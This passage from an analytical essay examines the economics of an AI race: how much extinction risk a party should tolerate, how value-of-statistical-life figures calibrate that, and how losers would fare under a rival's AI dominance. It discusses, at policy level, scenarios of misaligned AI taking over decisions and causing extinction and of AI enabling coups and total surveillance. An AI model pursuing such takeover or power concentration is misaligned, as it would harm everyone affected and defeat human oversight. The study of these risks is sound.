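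As a result, a party with log utility fears extreme poverty more than extinction. It ranks any consumption below 0.25% of the present level as worse than death. Starting from present conditions, it would accept up to a 53.5% chance of extinction for the thousandfold prize, but only up to a 33% chance of being left with a millionth of present consumption.

The alternative to racing matters at least as much as gamma. The last column of the table applies if the party could have 500 times present consumption without racing. With log utility, winning then adds only 0.69 units of utility, while extinction subtracts 12.2, so the tolerated risk falls from 53.5% to 5.4%. At gamma = 2, it falls from 14% to 0.014%, or one in 7,000. If the alternative is life as it is now, a party with a gamma of 1.5 or less should accept the 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume, but every party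 in the table should refuse it if the alternative is a reliable 500 times present consumption.

On the same scale, a loser who misses the expansion and stays at present consumption is 6.9 units worse off than a winner under log utility, and one who dies is 12.9 units worse off. A one-point rise in the chance of extinction therefore weighs as much as a 1.9-point rise in the chance of staying at present consumption. The ratio of the two losses is 7 at gamma = 2 and 13 at gamma = 3. This pattern differs from the one for tolerated risk. A higher gamma makes a loser's life at today's standard almost as good as winning, so more of the total loss comes from death.

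Longer lives change these results only if the party has to race to get them. Suppose the winner lives twice as long and, for simplicity, the party values each year of life equally whenever it comes. At gamma = 2, the extinction risk the party would tolerate rather than keep present conditions rises from 14% to 57%. If the guaranteed share brings wealth but no medical progress, the party should accept a 50% chance of extinction rather than take the share. If the share includes the same medicine, every utility doubles and the tolerated risk stays at 0.014%. Medical knowledge is cheap to copy once it exists, so a settlement could include it at little cost to the winner. A promised share without it would be a much weaker reason for restraint than its monetary value suggests.

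### A planner's willingness to pay

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same kind of function to ask how much a planner should give up for safety. In their model, AI takes over the main economic and political decisions. If its goals agree with human welfare, consumption grows by up to 40% a year. If they don't, humanity goes extinct, either immediately or after a delay. In their preferred case, with a growth rate of 30%, a discount rate of 3% and a gamma of 1.5, the planner should allow the takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner should allow the takeover only if extinction comes at least 196 years later. With log utility, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction.

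But even with log utility, Growiec and Prettner calculate that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In their model, the good future is worth as much as a constant yearly utility of about 20.8, so a 10% chance of losing it lowers expected utility by 2.08 a year. Cutting consumption to 12.5% of its level lowers utility by the same amount, because ln 0.125 = −2.08. To avoid certain extinction after a century, the planner would give up 92%. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, it would still give up at least 10% of consumption a year. A planner may accept a 45% risk when the only other choice is no takeover, and still be willing to give up a lot of consumption to reduce that risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

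The log results hardly depend on where the death point is. With Jones's b of 6, the planner would still give up about 80% of consumption to avoid the 10% risk. The 0.28% figure is much more sensitive to the death point. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum below which people die, and give life at that minimum the same utility as death, rather than adding a constant. This is a sensible way to define a death point, but their log-utility results require today's consumption to be about 47,000 times the minimum, which puts subsistence at roughly a dollar a year. With that ratio and a gamma of 1.5, a year of life is worth more than 400 years' consumption.

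With b = 6 and everything else in their preferred case unchanged, the tolerated risk at gamma = 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 16%. If the death point is 2% of present consumption, which requires b = 12, the tolerated risk is about 9%. In either case, a government with a gamma of 1.5 could accept a 1% risk of extinction, but it would still have good reason to refuse the gamble if the risk were as high as the higher estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect from AI experts, which run from about 50% to almost 100%.

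Growiec and Prettner add a caveat that applies to all these calculations, including Jones's. A CRRA function uses one parameter for both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and nobody knows whether the two are related. They call this "uncharted territory" and advise caution. Epstein-Zin-Weil utility, a more general type, separates attitudes to time from attitudes to risk. Córdoba and Ripoll use it to value longer lives, but Growiec and Prettner leave applying it to extinction for later work. They also doubt that a planner's preferences would decide the matter, because a few political leaders and company heads will probably choose for everyone, and their careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks.

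### Extinction and separate deaths

So far extinction has counted as the death of everyone alive. Jones says his planner regards a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He adds that many people feel the two should not be equivalent, and that accounting for this could lower the tolerated risk.

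In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain where the difference comes from. Suppose that each year a person has a 1% chance of dying and humanity has a separate 1% chance of going extinct. A purely selfish person treats the two risks alike and discounts the future by their sum, about 2% a year. Someone who cares about their family line as much as about themselves can hedge against their own death by having children. If births replace deaths, only the 1% extinction risk remains, because extinction kills the children too and nothing hedges against it.

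Their paper is named after a further consequence. Anyone who comes to believe extinction is more likely should discount the future more, which makes every investment that pays off later less attractive, including investment in preventing extinction. A yearly extinction risk of 1% reduces the present value of a benefit 50 years away by about 40%.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. If only the people alive at the time count, the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second prevents all future generations. Alexandrie and Eden call this the long-run argument for reducing extinction risk and point out that it relies on an assumption about the future size of the world's population.

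Counting future generations does not automatically make a race gamble less attractive, because those generations also enjoy the prize if the race succeeds. When every outcome except extinction lasts for the same number of generations at a constant standard of living, counting them multiplies every utility by the same number, so the tolerated risk doesn't change. Ordinary economic growth can lower the tolerated risk. At gamma = 2, descendants who grow richer by 2% a year without a race will come close to the upper limit of utility, so a race offers them little and risks everything they would have had. When Jones gives the future more weight, the tolerated risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at gamma = 2, provided that lives don't get longer. With log utility, faster growth never stops being valuable. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2%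 raises the risk that a planner accepts from 45% to 88% with log utility, but reduces that risk from 0.28% to 0.08% at gamma = 1.5.

Extinction would also destroy things that are not part of anyone's consumption. Growiec and Prettner mention human history and heritage, whose loss intuitively makes extinction worse than the sum of the individual deaths. A party can count this as an extra loss from extinction that winning does not increase. If that loss is as large as the value of life today, another 6 units, the tolerated extinction risk relative to present conditions falls from 53.5% to 37% under log utility and from 14% to 7.7% at gamma = 2. Relative to a guaranteed half, it falls from 5.4% to 3.7% under log utility and from 0.014% to 0.008% at gamma = 2.

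## What value-of-statistical-life estimates can and cannot calibrate

The figure of 6 for b, the utility of a year of life at today's consumption, comes from the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. The agency warns that this isn't what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

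### Where the estimates come from

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) in two main ways. Wage studies compare the pay of similar workers in jobs with different death rates. If an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year brings an extra $1,000 in pay, the implied VSL is $10 million. Economists also use surveys to ask people what they would pay for a smaller risk.

Wage studies use choices people make with real money, but the people who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, cite an analysis in which each additional 1 in 10,000 of yearly risk of death lowered the estimated VSL by about 30%. Surveys can cover any risk and any group of people, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

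*The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) reviews more than 60 studies from ten countries. According to EPA (2024), an ideal value-of-statistical-life (VSL) estimate would come from the people a policy affects and match the type of risk it reduces, but analysts usually lack the time and money to produce one, so they borrow existing estimates. A party that wants to value an AI catastrophe also has to borrow estimates, mostly from studies of dangerous jobs.

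US agencies now use higher values than the $10 million in the example. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.7 million today according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026).

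Political decisions can also change the value an agency assigns to preventing a death, even when what its citizens would pay to avoid one stays the same. In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance on the VSL (CPSC 2026). That guidance had valued people under 18 at twice the adult figure, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

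### From dollars to years of consumption

Converting a VSL into b takes two divisions. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) does the first by dividing a VSL of $10 million by 2023 American consumption per person, $56,000. He finds that the rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

The second division is by the years the person has left. A 40-year-old American can expect another 40.7 years. HHS discounts later years, as it does money, which leaves 23.1 years at a 3% rate and 13.7 at 7%. Dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives $611,000 per year of life, or about 11 years' consumption.

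The table does this for several values, using $56,000 throughout and ignoring two years of inflation. The last two columns use the running example, in which the winner gets 1,000 times present consumption, losing means extinction, and not racing leaves life as it is.

| VSL and method | Value of a year of life | b | Tolerated extinction risk, log utility | Tolerated extinction risk, gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
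| $10 million over 40 years, no discounting | $250,000 | 4.5 | 61% | 18% |
| $6.6 million (HHS low), 3% | $285,000 | 5.1 | 58% | 16% |
| $14.1 million (HHS central), no discounting | $346,000 | 6.2 | 53% | 14% |
| $14.1 million (HHS central), 3% | $611,000 | 11 | 39% | 8% |
| $21.5 million (HHS high), 3% | $930,000 | 17 | 29% | 6% |
| $14.1 million (HHS central), 7% | $1,030,000 | 18 | 27% | 5% |

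The first row has a b of 4.5 instead of 6 only because Jones's earlier paper used consumption of $40,000. The discount rate matters as much as the VSL, since spreading the same VSL over fewer years makes each year worth more. A fourfold range of b changes the tolerated risk by a factor of about two with log utility and between three and four at gamma = 2. At gamma = 2, a party should accept the 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume under the two lowest values of b, but not under the other four. With log utility, it should accept that risk in every row. If the party could reliably get 500 times present consumption without racing, it should reject the risk in every row, because the tolerated risk is then at most about 6%.

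### What Jones's model supports

Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much society should spend on making it safe. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). If the risk arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, he says, this could justify spending 5 to 10% of income a year, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

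Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 0.3% died despite the lost output. The benefit of giving up the 4% was the deaths that staying at home prevented, which the comparison leaves out. Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

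Jones models a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Unlimited spending could halve that risk, and spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Gamma is 2, and future generations get no weight. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also runs 10 million simulations with other values, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2%. Across these runs, the best share averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

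The 15.8% figure doesn't follow from these assumptions, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending that share for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income, but cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points, with a life worth 180 years of consumption, is worth only 0.6 years. The paper appears to mix units, since its equations measure spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years. If both are in ten-year units, the optimal spending in Jones's main case is zero. Spending 15.8% is then optimal for a 10% risk of extinction, and 8.3%, which Jones gives for a 0.5% risk, is optimal for a 5% risk.

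His conclusion that society should spend a lot on AI safety therefore holds only if the risk is higher than he assumes or can be reduced more cheaply. A higher risk is plausible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At those risks, the corrected model supports spending roughly 8 to 16% of GDP a year. At a 1% risk, it supports spending only on measures that work better than his main case assumes. Every version of the model relies on a guess about how much risk a year of GDP would remove.

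### Why small risks are a poor guide to large ones

EPA says its rules typically change a person's risk of dying by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. A 15% risk is 150 times as large. The rate at which people trade money for risk changes as the amounts grow.

The next table shows how quickly, using the same utility functions as before with b = 6. A person faces a one-time risk of losing the rest of their life. They can pay a fixed share of their consumption every year to remove the risk, or ask for a fixed raise in return for accepting it. The second column multiplies the risk by 6, which is the result of simply scaling up the VSL.

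| Risk of death | Scaled-up VSL | Most they would pay, log utility | Most they would pay, gamma = 2 | Smallest raise they would accept, log utility | Smallest raise they would accept, gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 26% | 23% | 37% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 38% | 95% | 200% |
| 15% | 90% | 59% | 47% | 188% | no raise is enough |
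| 50% | 300% | 95% | 75% | 40,000% | no raise is enough |

Scaling the VSL in proportion to the risk works well up to about 1%, so Jones's $100,000 is a fair estimate of what people would pay to avoid a 1% risk. For a 50% risk, the same method implies that people would pay three times everything they consume, which is impossible. People can't pay more than they have to avoid a risk, but the compensation they require to accept one has no limit. At gamma = 2, no raise makes up for a 15% risk, because even unlimited wealth would lift utility only from 6 to 7.

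If a party now lives without the risk and would create it by racing, scaling up the VSL understates the compensation it would need. A 90% raise would seem to make up for a 15% risk of death, when the true figure is 188% or infinite. If the danger exists anyway and the party is deciding what to pay to reduce it, scaling up the VSL overstates what anyone would pay.

Someone with log utility and someone with gamma = 2 have the same VSL in this table. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt explain why. Their formula for the VSL divides the difference in utility between living and dying by the expected value of one more dollar, and curvature doesn't appear in it. They also construct a risk-averse person who has the same VSL as someone indifferent to financial risk but would pay less than that person to remove a larger risk. So even a perfect VSL estimate can't show how a party should treat a 15% risk.

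The formula includes the risk a person already faces. Money matters less to people who may not live to spend it, so they give up more of it for the same reduction in risk. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. Someone with a 50% chance of dying and no interest in leaving an inheritance has twice the VSL of someone in no danger. Most people want to leave something to their children, which weakens the effect, but after an extinction no heirs would be alive to inherit. A government that expects its rival's race to end in disaster should therefore pay more to lower that risk by one percentage point than an ordinary VSL implies.

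### The conflict with estimates of gamma

How the VSL varies with income is also evidence about gamma, because concave utility implies that richer people will pay more for the same safety. Under CRRA utility, a 1% rise in consumption raises the VSL by gamma percent, plus a little more because the extra consumption also makes life better. With b = 6, the VSL rises by about 1.2% for log utility (gamma = 1) and 2.2% at gamma = 2.

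Viscusi and Aldy found that the value of a statistical life rises by only 0.5 to 0.6% for each 1% increase in income. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, which draws on surveys, reports 0.55% in richer countries and 1% in poorer ones. HHS assumes 1%. *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion* (Kaplow 2005) points out that figures this low conflict with the gammas above 1 that financial economists estimate, and are hard to reconcile even with a gamma below 1.

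Taken literally, an increase of 0.55% implies a gamma of about 0.4. At that value, a party would accept a 95% chance of extinction for the thousandfold prize. This result casts doubt on the extrapolation and does not justify racing. The income estimates may be too low, or people may treat a risk to their lives differently from a risk to their savings, so no single utility function fits both. Either way, a calculation that takes b from wage studies and gamma from financial markets, as Jones's models do, combines conflicting evidence.

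### Private choices and a state's decision

A worker offered a dangerous job can turn it down, and gets extra pay for accepting it. In an AI race, a few leaders impose the risk on everyone else, including people who would have refused it at any price. Government analysts also accept imposed risks, but on a small scale. As EPA explains, a policy passes a cost-benefit test if the people who gain could in principle compensate those who lose, even if they never do. Extinction would rule out even this hypothetical compensation, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

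The total also depends on whose deaths a state counts. At $10 million a life, an extra 1% chance of extinction costs 340 million Americans $34 trillion, more than a year of US GDP. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a government that counts only its own citizens leaves out most of the deaths.

Adding up the values of individual lives may also be wrong when everyone dies together, as Jones acknowledged in his 2024 paper. The economist Judith Chevalier tested this assumption on asteroid defence in *Existential AI risk* (2025). She estimated that American spending of about $3 billion had halved the risk of a strike fatal to the country or a large part of it, which reduced each American's risk of death over ten years by 12 in a million. If the government had chosen the budget by valuing individual lives, it would have valued each one at about $0.75 million, a tenth of Jones's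 benchmark of $7.5 million.

Chevalier's estimate is probably somewhat low, because about 40% of the risk she counts comes from asteroids that would destroy a single American city rather than kill 340 million people. Leaving these out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the official figures. But a small budget doesn't prove that people care little about extinction. In a 2023 poll she cites, only 9% of American adults said that NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. She suggests that the public may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, and that a country has less reason to pay for protection that other countries get for free. Both points also apply to AI, so state spending on safety is poor evidence of how bad citizens think extinction would be.

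The estimates leave out children and future people because they don't take dangerous jobs or answer surveys. Bommier and Villeneuve (2008), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, argue that the standard model puts too little weight on saving the young because it ignores people's dislike of uncertainty about how long they will live. Analysts have to choose a value for people not yet born. When Jones adds one future generation as large as today's population, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, his recommended spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With the units corrected, it rises from zero to about 5%. The right figure depends on how much future people matter, which can't be inferred from the pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

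### What a VSL can price

In a race gamble, a VSL can put a price on a small increase in the chance of death, about 1% or less. For larger risks, it supplies one input, b, which is uncertain by about a factor of four, and the party has to get the curvature from another source.

A VSL does not include the value of liberty or sovereignty. If a rival took over a country without killing anyone or changing people's incomes, a cost-benefit analysis based on the VSL would show no loss. An analyst who relied on that analysis would advise the government to surrender rather than accept even a tiny extra risk of extinction.

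A value-of-statistical-life estimate can show how bad subordination would have to be to justify a given risk of extinction. Suppose racing raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point and lowers the chance of subordination by 20 points. At $10 million per statistical life, the extra risk costs each person $100,000. If we ignore the prize for winning, racing is worthwhile only if escaping subordination is worth at least $500,000 to each person, or about nine years' consumption. We can't tell from wage studies and safety surveys whether it is, because none of the people in them were giving up their vote, their legal rights or their country's independence.

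## Life for the losers under a rival's AI-enabled dominance

Whether escaping subordination is worth nine years' consumption depends on what subordination is like. The running example has so far described only the loser's consumption, leaving out safety, rights and the chance of recovery.

### Four losing conditions

| Condition | Consumption | Safety | Rights | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
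| Poorer but independent | Perhaps above today's, far below the winner's | Own police and army | As before | Good, because the loser can copy the technology |
| Economically dependent | Probably above today's while the winner keeps supplying | Own police, but defence relies on systems the winner can switch off | As before on paper, but the winner can punish unwelcome decisions | Fair, if other suppliers appear |
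| Stripped of sovereignty | Whatever the ruler allows | The ruler's police and army | Private rights may survive, but nobody can remove the government | Poor without the ruler's consent |
| Subjugated | Anything from comfort to starvation | No protection from the ruler | None | Close to none |

The line between dependence and lost sovereignty is hard to draw. If a country relies on another's AI systems to run its hospitals, banks and power grid, its parliament can still vote as it likes, but it can't risk passing a law that would provoke the supplier into switching them off.

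### Whether a lead is enough to take control

People who want to race usually have the two worst conditions in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose racing, summarize the case for it in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The case for racing assumes that whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to abolish free elections and control populations everywhere. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". These statements are poor evidence of what the wider public fears,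 because they come from people who argue for racing, some of whom invest in it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first is enough for dominance. AI may improve gradually, in which case a very advanced system could overwhelm a rival that has today's AI but not a rival one step behind. On their hypothetical scale of capability, the leader might need to reach level 30 while its competitors are still at level 15. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think a lead in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in the robotics needed to build them quickly has been slow. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would also have to undermine its deterrent.

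A long lead is also hard to keep. Followers can train their systems on the outputs of the leader's models, which is cheaper than advancing the frontier. They can also steal the models. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced states. A state that expects to be dominated may sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

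AI systems may one day speed up AI research so much that a small lead becomes an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that such fast progress also makes humans more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no state has the advantage. They don't consider any of this conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the expected benefits of racing only modestly.

Their arguments apply best to a superpower that comes second. Few states have the spies to steal a frontier model or the missiles to threaten a data centre. A medium-sized country without nuclear weapons could be at the leader's mercy even if China and the United States never dominate each other. Using sabotage or bombing to preserve independence also risks war, which is itself a losing outcome.

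If no lead is ever decisive, the losers are poorer but remain independent and have a chance of catching up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that this makes losing much less terrible. Winning is also worth less, because the winner can't take everything.

### What a winner could afford to give away

If the winner does take control, some benefits would reach the loser even if the winner were not generous, because anyone can use a new medicine once its formula is public, and AI would make many traded goods cheaper. Other benefits would depend on the winner, who could be generous while giving up very little.

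In the running example, the winner has 1,000 times present consumption. If it gives 1% of that to a losing population of the same size, the losers' consumption rises from 1 to 11 times the present level. With log utility, the gift lowers the winner's utility by 0.01 and raises each loser's by 2.4. A winner who cares about the losers even 1/240 as much as about itself should make the gift. At gamma = 2, caring 1/90,000 as much is enough.

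The gift per person would be smaller if a single country won against the rest of the world, but still large. There are about 24 other people for each American. If Americans became 1,000 times richer and gave away 1%, everyone else would receive about $23,000 a year, which is more than most people consume now. Rich countries now give about 0.3% of their national income in official aid. Even at that rate, each person outside the United States would receive about $7,000 a year.

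This calculation assumes a winner who cares at least slightly about the losers. A ruler who enjoys being above others puts a negative weight on their welfare and won't pay to improve it, however little it costs. The losers also have no claim to the money. If a later ruler stops the payments, they can't do anything about it, because they have nothing to sell and no means of resisting.

### A ruler who does not need subjects

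Rulers have always needed other people to grow food, pay taxes and fight. This has given subjects some power, because a regime falls when enough soldiers and officials refuse to obey. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. They are mainly concerned with small groups seizing power in their own country. If that happened in the state that won an AI race, most of its citizens could be among the losers.

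80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises the economist Bryan Caplan's explanation of why totalitarian regimes have not lasted. Some fell to foreign armies, as Nazi Germany did, and others softened under new leaders, as the Soviet Union did under Khrushchev after Stalin's death. The new leaders relaxed their rule partly because they knew that people lived better elsewhere. On Econlib (2005), Caplan called this a dilemma for the regime. It can keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world and fall behind its rivals, or let them learn about it and risk their losing faith in the system.

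A totalitarian ruler of the whole world would escape the dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind. It would also have no foreign armies to fear, and its subjects could not emigrate, a danger that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees in any world government. Caplan adds that better surveillance and longer-lived leaders would make such a regime more stable. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, expects AI to allow detailed automatic monitoring of everything that happens in public. Dafoe also lists lie detection, social manipulation and autonomous weapons.

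Technology also helps resistance. Ord mentions encrypted messages and thinks the two forces may stay in balance. On Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours believes the risk is much lower, but its overview of the problem lists gaining control of a large part of the world as the regime's first obstacle. A rival with decisive AI dominance has already overcome that obstacle, so if the rival is totalitarian, the danger is much greater than either estimate suggests.

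### What conquerors have done with the conquered

Past conquerors needed their subjects, but this often did not protect the subjects from repression. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless invaders can exploit an industrial society by repressing its opposition and forcing it to collaborate. National resistance rarely made an occupation unprofitable. More developed societies were easier to exploit because the occupier had more ways to apply economic pressure and the population had more reason to cooperate. Liberman considered it a conservative estimate that a vassal is worth half as much economically as a committed ally. The historian Alex Danchev, reviewing the book in *Vassals can be good for you*, distrusted its confidence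 and asked whether conquest was paying in Bosnia or Chechnya.

If Liberman is right, a rich country can't count on making itself unprofitable to rule. But an occupier who wants a country's output has to keep most of its workers alive, which gave people in occupied France and Belgium some protection. German planners wanted grain and land from the Soviet Union, and they expected tens of millions of its people to starve (Kay, *Exploitation, Resettlement, Mass Murder*, 2006). Settlers in German South West Africa, now Namibia, also wanted land, and the colonial army killed most of the Herero people between 1904 and 1908. Needing people's labour did not guarantee decent treatment either. King Leopold II's regime in the Congo depended on African workers to collect rubber, and it drove them so brutally that millions died.

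The occupations that began in 1945 support the hopeful case. The United States and its allies rebuilt West Germany and Japan as democracies and gave up control within about a decade, and both countries soon became richer than they had been before the war. East Germans lost the same war, but because the Soviet Union occupied them, they spent the next four decades under one-party rule and ended up much poorer than West Germans.

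The United States was also generous because it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. A winner with decisive AI dominance would have no such rival, so it would not need allies.

According to Fazal's *State Death* (2008), half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, and states that lay between two rivals were the most likely to disappear. Their disappearance did not necessarily harm their people; the inhabitants of Tuscany, for example, became Italians. Few states have disappeared since 1945, which Fazal credits to a norm against conquest that the United States has promoted. She later described Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the most threatening test of that norm since the end of the Second World War. The norm can protect the loser of an AI race only if some other state is strong enough to enforce it, and if the United States won, it would have to enforce the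 norm against itself.

AI would weaken conquerors' reasons to exploit the conquered, but also their reasons to keep them alive. A ruler whose machines do all the work has no use for forced labour and could keep its subjects in comfort for a tiny fraction of its income. It could also let them starve without losing anything it needs. The subjects' treatment would therefore depend far more on the ruler's character than it did under earlier conquests. History is a weak guide to how well they would be treated, because few past conquerors could have managed without the people they ruled.

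### Putting a price on lost freedom

To place these conditions on the utility scale, a party needs to know how bad it is to lose freedom while income stays the same. One method is to find the consumption equivalent, the cut in consumption that a free person would find as bad as losing their freedom. If losing freedom costs f units of utility, a loser who consumes c is as well off as a free person who consumes e, where

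u(e) = u(c) − f

Surveys offer a way to estimate f. For the discussion paper *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adsera, Arenas and Boix (2026) showed people in eight countries eight pairs of imaginary societies and asked which one in each pair they would choose. The societies varied at random in the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, social mobility, public health care, safety at night and whether the people elected the national government. From these choices, Adsera and colleagues calculated how much extra income would make up for losing free elections.

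The table shows each country's median answer as a percentage of its average income. The last two columns convert this raise into the cut that would lose someone on an average income as much utility as the raise would add. For a raise of x, the cut is x/(1 + x) with log utility and x/(1 + 2x) at gamma = 2.

| Country | Raise that makes up for losing elections | Equally bad cut, log utility | Equally bad cut, gamma = 2 |
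|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 170% | 63% | 39% |
| United States | 119% | 54% | 35% |
| Mexico | 90% | 47% | 32% |
| South Africa | 80% | 44% | 31% |
| Philippines | 67% | 40% | 29% |
| India (urban) | 46% | 32% | 24% |
| Singapore | 41% | 29% | 23% |
| China (urban) | 27% | 21% | 18% |

The median American would find losing elections as bad as losing between a third and a half of their income. In the units of the earlier sections, this is a loss of 0.54 to 0.78 years' consumption for every year without elections, or 22 to 31 years' consumption over the 40 years that a 40-year-old has left. A loss of nine years' consumption is enough to justify accepting one extra percentage point of extinction risk to reduce the risk of subordination by 20 points, and the median American's loss is well above that. For the median Chinese respondent, the loss is nine or ten years' consumption, so the same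 trade roughly breaks even.

These figures are rough. Adserà and colleagues calculate the raise as if each extra unit of income were worth the same, although their own data show that it isn't, and the respondents were judging imaginary societies, so their choices had no consequences for them. An earlier paper, *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023), put the raise higher, concluding that incomes in Brazil, France and the United States would have to roughly triple before people gave up elections. But the highest income it offered was only 1.25 times the national average, so the tripling is an extrapolation. The 2026 study offered up to 2.8 times the average, a range that includes its estimate for the United States.

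Researchers could also measure the value of freedom in terms of health instead of money. AlphaGalileo's *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* describes a study in which Americans weighed, among other things, the ability to climb a flight of stairs against an assurance that their country protects democratic freedoms. A health measure wouldn't depend on how quickly the value of extra income declines, and it would be easier to compare with the risk of death.

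### A rich loser without freedom

In the 2026 survey, free elections made a society more attractive by about the same amount whether people pictured having a high income or a low one. Those picturing a high income wanted a bigger raise to give elections up, but only because extra money meant less to them. This suggests that losing elections lowers utility by about the same amount at any income. If that also holds at incomes far above those in the survey, we can calculate how a generous ruler's subjects would fare.

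The next table uses the median American's answer to value the loss of elections. Subjugation also includes constant fear. Adsera and colleagues found that living somewhere people are frequently, rather than rarely, afraid to walk alone at night is about as bad as the loss of elections, and that a raise of roughly 95% of average income would make up for it. The consumption levels are guesses meant to illustrate each condition. As before, the winner has 1,000 times present consumption and the guaranteed share is 500 times.

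| Loser's condition | Loser's consumption | Equally good free and safe life, log utility | Equally good free and safe life, gamma = 2 | Tolerated loss probability, log utility | Tolerated loss probability, gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30% | 11% |
| Economically dependent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15% | 1.0% |
| Stripped of sovereignty, rich | 100 | 46 | 1.8 | 22% | 0.18% |
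| Stripped of sovereignty, at today's consumption | 1 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 9.0% | 0.065% |
| Subjugated, rich | 100 | 23 | 0.96 | 18% | 0.10% |
| Subjugated, poor | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6.5% | 0.009% |

With log utility, losing elections is as bad as losing 54% of consumption, whether the loser is rich or poor. Becoming 100 times richer under the new ruler more than makes up for it. At gamma = 2, the same population is only as well off as a free one with 1.8 times present consumption. If its people also live in fear, they are slightly worse off than the average free person today. Wealth can compensate for only so much because utility at gamma = 2 can rise at most 1 unit above today's level.

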